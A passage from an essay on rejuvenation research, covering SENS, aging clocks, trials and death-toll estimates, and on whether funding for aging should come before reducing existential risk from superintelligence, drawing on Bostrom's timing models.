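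Research funded with the smaller sums had mixed results. In 2019, de Grey was pleased with the work on moving mitochondrial genes into the cell's nucleus, which had gone better than he expected after a first success in 2016. But his foundation had given up on its cancer program, WILT, which aimed to remove the genes that cells use to lengthen their telomeres so that tumors could not keep growing. The foundation had looked for the genes behind one of the ways that cancers lengthen telomeres, and de Grey said the work "was not successful enough to continue with". He added that immunotherapy, which turns the immune system against cancer, was doing so well that WILT might be unnecessary.

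Outside scientists may therefore solve one of the seven problems in another way. That would be good for patients, but it makes SENS look less like a finished plan that needs only funding. De Grey himself put the chance of reaching escape velocity by around 2035 at only about 50%, because researchers were just starting on the hardest parts and would not properly begin to combine therapies for a few more years.

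Private investors funded a larger test at Unity Biotechnology, which was developing drugs to destroy senescent cells and had gone public by 2019 at a valuation of at least $100 million. Unity had the money to run a proper trial in macular edema, a swelling at the back of the eye, but the drug did not do well enough, and the company closed in 2025. Reason blamed both the results and a terrible market in which Unity could not raise more money. The trial tested one drug in one part of the body, so it is weak evidence about clearing senescent cells elsewhere.

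Plasmapheresis, which removes and replaces the liquid part of the blood, has also disappointed. One expert in the Lifespan Research Institute's review of 2025 said it had looked compelling in animals, but that a couple of human studies largely failed to show convincing improvement in molecular signs of aging.

Partial reprogramming has attracted a lot of money by the field's standards, and Reason described Altos Labs, one company working on it, as having "immense funding". In April 2026, a doctor injected the reprogramming treatment ER-100 into the eye of a man with advanced glaucoma (Max 2026, *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?*). According to Contrary Research, as of June scientists had shown rejuvenation in mice but had not verifiably tested it in humans.

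Weinstein's point about overlapping causes suggests testing several treatments together. The Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation, which de Grey founded and where Wood has his role, is doing this in a project called Robust Mouse Rejuvenation. It gives large numbers of mice combinations of treatments that have each lengthened the lives of mice when started in middle age. By December 2024, the foundation had posted interim results from the first trial and plans for a second. If mice on several treatments live much longer than mice on the best single one, repairing one kind of damage at a time looks like a sound plan. If they don't, the treatments may be acting on the same damage or interfering with each other. Wood thinks even a superintelligence would find it hard to predict which combinations will work. More money would let the foundation test more combinations at once, but it would still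 have to wait for the mice to grow old.

Money is plainly short for many projects of this kind. At the end of 2025, Reason described nearly three years of scarce investment in biotechnology. Investors mostly backed companies that had already completed early human trials, and Reason thought nearly all the most promising work on aging was at an earlier stage. Most companies could not pay for a trial, however good their therapy was. Reason has a company in the same position and so has an interest in saying this. Still, one trial of a drug combination against senescent cells, in people with mild cognitive impairment, had only 12 patients, which is very few.

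### Measuring aging in people

Researchers also lack an agreed way to measure whether a treatment for aging works in humans, as Reason complained in Fight Aging!'s *A Popular Science Article on the Pace of Progress*. Funding has not yet produced one. Without it, people can treat good and bad approaches as equals. A reliable measure that gave an answer in months would shorten both *R* and *D*.

The main candidates for the missing tool are aging clocks, programs that estimate a person's biological age from measurements such as blood protein levels. Researchers build them with machine learning, so AI is already supplying part of it. In September 2026, scientists reported that rentosertib, a drug designed with AI, had made patients look younger on six such clocks (Öz, 2026, *AI-Designed Drug Makes Patients' Blood Look Biologically Younger, Study Shows*). Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic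 pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease that becomes more common with age.

The largest reduction was six years. But the patients were ill, and a drug that treats their lungs might make their blood look younger without affecting aging elsewhere. Garth (2026), in *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test*, says the key question is how to separate the two effects. A trial in healthy older people would help answer it.

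Alex Zhavoronkov, who founded Insilico Medicine, the developer of rentosertib, is cautious too. He told Negrin Ochoa (2026), in *Insilico's Co-CEO Has Big Hopes*, that proving the drug slows or reverses aging would take a decade, if regulators approve it at all. He called the idea that AI has brought doubled lifespans within reach "absolute nonsense". He had already told Fortune (2025) not to expect multiple dramatic miracles in the next ten years. His caution is easier to believe because he sells AI drug discovery and would gain from promising more.

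Some writers want to use AI for aging research without waiting for strong AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Life Extension* recommends using current AI to find better measures of aging and promising drug combinations, so that people alive today can survive until more advanced AI appears. Reason similarly remarked in 2011 that any system that helps biologists manage information will speed up their work.

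In the December 2025 review, Reason mentions machine learning only as the standard way to build aging clocks, and warns that even the leading clocks need much more checking against treatments known to change death rates slightly. Reason still prefers SENS as a guide to what to treat and blames slow progress on a lack of investment. The review describes a dark year-end joke in the longevity industry, in which people point to signs that funding is about to recover, then remember saying the same thing the year before. It does not revisit whether strong AI might come first.

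## Deaths from aging and what transhumanists should fund first

Reason argues that money does more good in rejuvenation research than elsewhere because so many people die of aging. In April 2006, in Fight Aging!'s *Kurzweil, Radical Life Extension at the Futurist*, Reason wrote that a hundred thousand people die every day, and that each day of delay "carries a huge toll in lives and pain". Fight Aging!'s *It is Vital to Accelerate Development of Means to Effectively Treat* (2016) and *Aging Research Should be Far More of a Priority* (about 2020) both give the figure as more than 100,000. At 100,000 deaths a day, 36.5 million people would die during a one-year delay in a cure.

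The figure is still about right, and may now be slightly low. The philosophers Julian Savulescu and Nick Bostrom, with Aubrey de Grey, put deaths at 150,000 a day, 100,000 of them age-related, in a text based on a January 2009 talk at the World Economic Forum. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) puts the total at 170,000. If two-thirds of those deaths are still age-related, aging kills about 113,000 people a day, or 41 million a year. Wood's *Removing the pressure to rush* (2026) puts the share at 70%, which would make it 119,000 a day.

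"Age-related" is a loose category. It covers deaths from diseases that become more likely with age, such as heart disease and most cancers, even when the person who dies is a middle-aged smoker.

The yearly figure holds even if not everyone gets the therapies at once. If the number of deaths they prevent rises over decades to 36.5 million a year, delaying the whole rise by a year still leads to 36.5 million more deaths in the end. But the figure depends on the therapies eventually preventing every death from aging. If they prevented half, a year's delay would lead to half as many additional deaths.

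### A hundred trillion dollars a year

Reason has also used a larger number, from a lecture that the nanomedicine researcher Robert Freitas gave in November 2002. *Five Years of Fight Aging* (2009) quotes the lecture, and Reason republished a version of it on the blog. In *Death is an Outrage*, Freitas counted nearly 55 million deaths in 2001, of which about 52 million were "natural", meaning not due to accidents, suicide or war. The 52 million includes children who died of infections, whom rejuvenation therapies would not have saved, so it is not a count of deaths from aging.

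Freitas estimated what these deaths cost. He started with economists' figures for the value of a life at each age, which fall as people get older and have fewer years left. Using the ages at which Americans died in 2000, he calculated an average of about $2 million per death. For 52 million deaths a year, that comes to $104 trillion, which he rounded to $100 trillion. By his figures, that was three times the world's annual economic output and slightly more than all its tangible wealth.

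Freitas's estimate of the loss is three times the world's output, so it cannot be a measure of lost output. Economists usually get such values from what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying, so the total mostly reflects how much people want to stay alive. Freitas also applied American values to the whole world. People in poor countries can pay far less, so local figures would give a much smaller total, although hardly anyone would conclude that their lives matter less. His total would be larger if he had counted the many years a working rejuvenation therapy would give each person, instead of the few they had left under existing medicine. The estimate conveys that the problem is enormous, but it is too rough for choosing between charities.

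### The same deaths as a reason to build AI

The death toll from aging is a reason to hurry, whichever route is fastest. Freitas used it to argue for tiny machines that would enter each cell, clear out the junk and replace the chromosomes. Wood has often heard people who hold the AI-first view use it too, arguing that superintelligence might kill a great many people, but aging certainly will without major progress in AI. On this reasoning, each day's delay in building superintelligence means around 100,000 more deaths.

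In a careful version of this argument, Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In his simplest model, people now alive have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. He assumes that if it goes well, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years (1 divided by 0.0007). Let *x* be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone immediately. Launching it raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so any risk below about 97% is worth taking.

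That result comes from comparing an immediate launch with never launching. In Bostrom's more realistic models, developers can wait while safety improves, and the best delay is often between a few months and a few years. He also notes that few people would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining life or end it. When he allows for this caution, the best launch date moves later.

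In 2009, Bostrom joined Savulescu and de Grey in calling for "a war on aging". He has used the daily death toll both to ask for rejuvenation research and to argue that superintelligence may be worth a large risk. The 2009 text suggested testing any problem that longer lives might cause by asking whether it is bad enough to justify up to 100,000 deaths a day. Boredom clearly isn't, but the answer is less obvious for a delay that would make AI safer, because the delay might prevent human extinction.

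### Aging or catastrophe

Some transhumanists have thought that extinction was also the greater danger to their own long lives. Michael Anissimov made this argument on his blog, Accelerating Future. Reason replied on Fight Aging! in September 2006 with *Reducing Future Existential Risks Versus First Things First*, the same month the site reported that the investor Peter Thiel was giving $3.5 million to the Methuselah Foundation. Reason quoted Anissimov with approval the following year.

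Anissimov had been writing about how easily people could cause mayhem with molecular manufacturing, a future technology for building things molecule by molecule. He told life extensionists that the greatest threat to a longer life was existential risk, including arms races over superintelligence and nanotechnology, rather than aging, "which we will eventually defeat cleanly". He concluded that reducing these risks would add more to a person's expected lifespan than anything else could.

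Reason called this "too damn optimistic". Even the younger readers of the blog would die of aging unless an all-out effort began soon, and nobody had yet built a research establishment for aging as large as those for cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Reason expected a generation of longevity medicine to come before the earliest molecular manufacturing. People had to start that work first if they were ever to have "the luxury of focusing exclusively" on the existential risks of later decades.

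Much of the disagreement is about the word "eventually". Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% risk that a catastrophe kills everyone before rejuvenation therapies arrive, and that a particular person, if there is no catastrophe, has an 80% risk of dying of aging before then. That person's chance of reaching the therapies is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%. Cutting the aging risk by one percentage point raises this to 18.9%, while cutting the catastrophe risk by one point raises it to only 18.2%. With these numbers, Reason is right by a wide margin. If both risks are 10%, cutting either by one point adds 0.9 points, and if the catastrophe risk is larger, Anissimov is right.

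The answer therefore depends on a person's age. An 82-year-old is very likely to die before the therapies arrive, much more so than a child. In *Considering the Experience of Being One of the Last Mortals* (Fight Aging!, May 2019), Reason found it hard to believe that scientists would fail to solve aging in time for children alive then. For those children, even a modest risk of catastrophe could be a larger danger than aging.

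The example is also unfair to Anissimov because it stops when the therapies arrive. Small continuing risks matter a lot to someone who hopes to live for centuries. A person with a 0.07% yearly risk of death can expect to live about 1,400 more years, but adding a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe cuts this to about 590. Reason would presumably reply that people can work on those later risks once they are no longer dying of aging.

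That reply depends on events happening in the order Reason expected in 2006, with the therapies first and the new existential risks decades later. Some AI forecasters now expect machines to outperform top human experts within a few years, which would reverse that order. If they are right, "first things first" is a reason to start with the risks from AI.

### What a percentage point costs

Nobody knows how much it would cost to lower either risk by one percentage point. In the first example, lowering the aging risk by a point is worth four and a half times as much as lowering the catastrophe risk by a point. But if it costs ten times as much, money does more good when spent on reducing the catastrophe risk.

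*Fighting Aging as an Effective Altruism Cause* estimates that starting trials of metformin, a diabetes drug that might slow aging, would save 250 million people at $0.24 each, or about $60 million in total. The drug would be meant to keep people alive until later therapies arrive, so the estimate depends on the drug working, people taking it and the cure arriving in time. But in *The Problem with Focusing on Healthspan*, published on Fight Aging! in May 2017, Reason grouped metformin trials with supplements and other efforts that could add only a few years, and worried that such work would crowd out SENS.

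*Why effective altruists ought to consider donating to hasten* compares aging research with the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, by the number of deaths that each prevents per dollar. The comparison treats the death of an 85-year-old as equal to that of a small child, which is reasonable if a cure would give both of them centuries of life, but not if it would give the 85-year-old three more years. The evidence for bed nets is also far better, because people already use them and researchers can count the results, whereas nobody knows how much sooner a donation would bring a cure for aging.

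### People who have not been born

So far, the comparison has counted only people who are alive now. If there are 8 billion of them, then in the first example, cutting the aging risk by one percentage point lets 72 million more people reach the therapies, while cutting the catastrophe risk by one point lets 16 million more reach them. But if the catastrophe is extinction, it also prevents everyone who would have been born later. If 800 billion people could live in the future, cutting the risk of extinction by one point protects an average of 8 billion future lives, and the ranking reverses. Curing aging a little sooner makes much less difference to these people, because most of them would be born after the cure anyway.

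Longtermists, who think that improving the long-term future is among the most important moral priorities, generally reason in this way. Bostrom calls this the impersonal perspective, and he calls the view that considers only existing people the person-affecting perspective. He says he showed in 2003 that, on the impersonal view, even very long delays to technology can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk. His 2026 models use the person-affecting view, so his 97% figure is not a reply to longtermists. In a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he had planned to cover the impersonal view too but left it out to keep the text from getting longer.

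People who reject the longtermist ranking usually deny that failing to create someone is as bad as letting someone die. Savulescu and his co-authors argued for this in 2009 on the grounds that few people think they have a duty to have children, so any duty to create new generations must be weak. They were answering the objection that the old should make way for the young, but the argument also counts against giving enormous weight to possible future people. It is not decisive, since someone can think that no couple has to have children and still think human extinction would be terrible.

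Reason has given longtermists an argument for caring about aging on their own terms. In the same month as the reply to Anissimov, Reason argued that people feel freer to ruin a future they do not expect to live in, much as Vinge later suggested that the very long-lived would think long term. If so, longer lives might make people more careful about existential risk. This is plausible, but people would first have to believe that they were going to live that long. The change would therefore take decades, too late to help with a superintelligence that arrived in 2028.

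### The appeal to rationalists and effective altruists

Reason appealed to effective altruists and rationalists in *Asking Rationalists to be Rational About Treating Aging as a Medical Condition*, an undated post whose number on the blog places it between May 2017 and May 2019. Rationalists, a community that overlaps with effective altruists, try to reason more accurately and act on the results. Reason thought both groups took some interest in radical life extension, but less than was rational. Reason argued that the "only rational use for excess capital" was to speed up rejuvenation biotechnology, because being alive and healthy makes every other option possible. People could donate to groups such as the SENS Research Foundation or invest in startups like Reason's own.

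The argument shows that survival matters, but not, as Reason wanted, that aging is the threat to tackle first. Being alive is necessary for nearly everything else, which is equally a reason to prevent a pandemic or an AI catastrophe.

The argument also mixes self-interest with altruism. If a donation brought a cure forward by one day, it might save 100,000 lives, but the donor would gain only one day. Most people could do more for their own survival by exercising. The strong case for donating is therefore altruistic, and altruists have to compare aging with every other cause.

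Some rationalists reply that strong AI will probably arrive before any major rejuvenation therapy and will then either kill everyone or quickly cure aging, so today's research will have made little difference. The forecasts of 2026 make this reply much stronger than it was in 2018. But AI could take longer than expected, governments could halt its development, or developers could deliberately build systems too limited to take over medicine. Even a very capable AI might need experiments and trials that researchers could start now. The value of today's research depends largely on how likely these possibilities are, and someone who gives them a combined chance of 30% should still want a good deal of it.

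Longtermists instead reply that extinction would be worse than aging even if strong AI were a long way off. Better news about rejuvenation therapies would not change their view much unless it also changed the risk of extinction.

### Whether hopelessness about aging makes people reckless

Wood hypothesizes that people who see no hope of curing aging by ordinary means become more willing to accept the risks of superintelligence, and that credible progress on aging would make them less willing. If he is right, one donation could reduce both of the risks that Reason and Anissimov argued about. Wood presents this as an addition to work on AI safety and regulation, which he does not want cut to pay for it.

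Bostrom's simplest model shows why the hypothesis makes sense. If people now alive had an even chance of getting the same therapies without superintelligence, their life expectancy without it would be 720 years, halfway between 40 and 1,400. The highest risk worth taking for superintelligence would then fall from 97% to about 49%. Bostrom also points out that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for safer AI at a lower risk of death than ten years of waiting carries now. The effect is smaller in some of his models, because people who care less about the distant future still want the benefits of AI soon.

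These calculations concern what people would have reason to do, while Wood's hypothesis is about what they actually do. His evidence is mainly the arguments he has heard. He accepts that profit, geopolitics and personal prestige also drive AI developers to hurry. Good results in mice would not reduce those pressures, and might even increase enthusiasm for AI if AI had helped produce the results. A survey could at least show whether people who are pessimistic about aging research accept more AI risk than similar optimists.

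Wood also has a stake in the conclusion, since the post asks readers to fund his foundation's Robust Mouse Rejuvenation project. The project aims to at least double the remaining lifespan of middle-aged mice. Its first round combined four treatments, whose benefits added up but fell short of that goal, and the second round will use eight. Wood thinks even partial success would weaken the claim that only superintelligence can cure aging. But he thinks full success is more likely to come from a later project, finishing by the end of 2030, and by then developers may already have built the AI he hopes to slow down.
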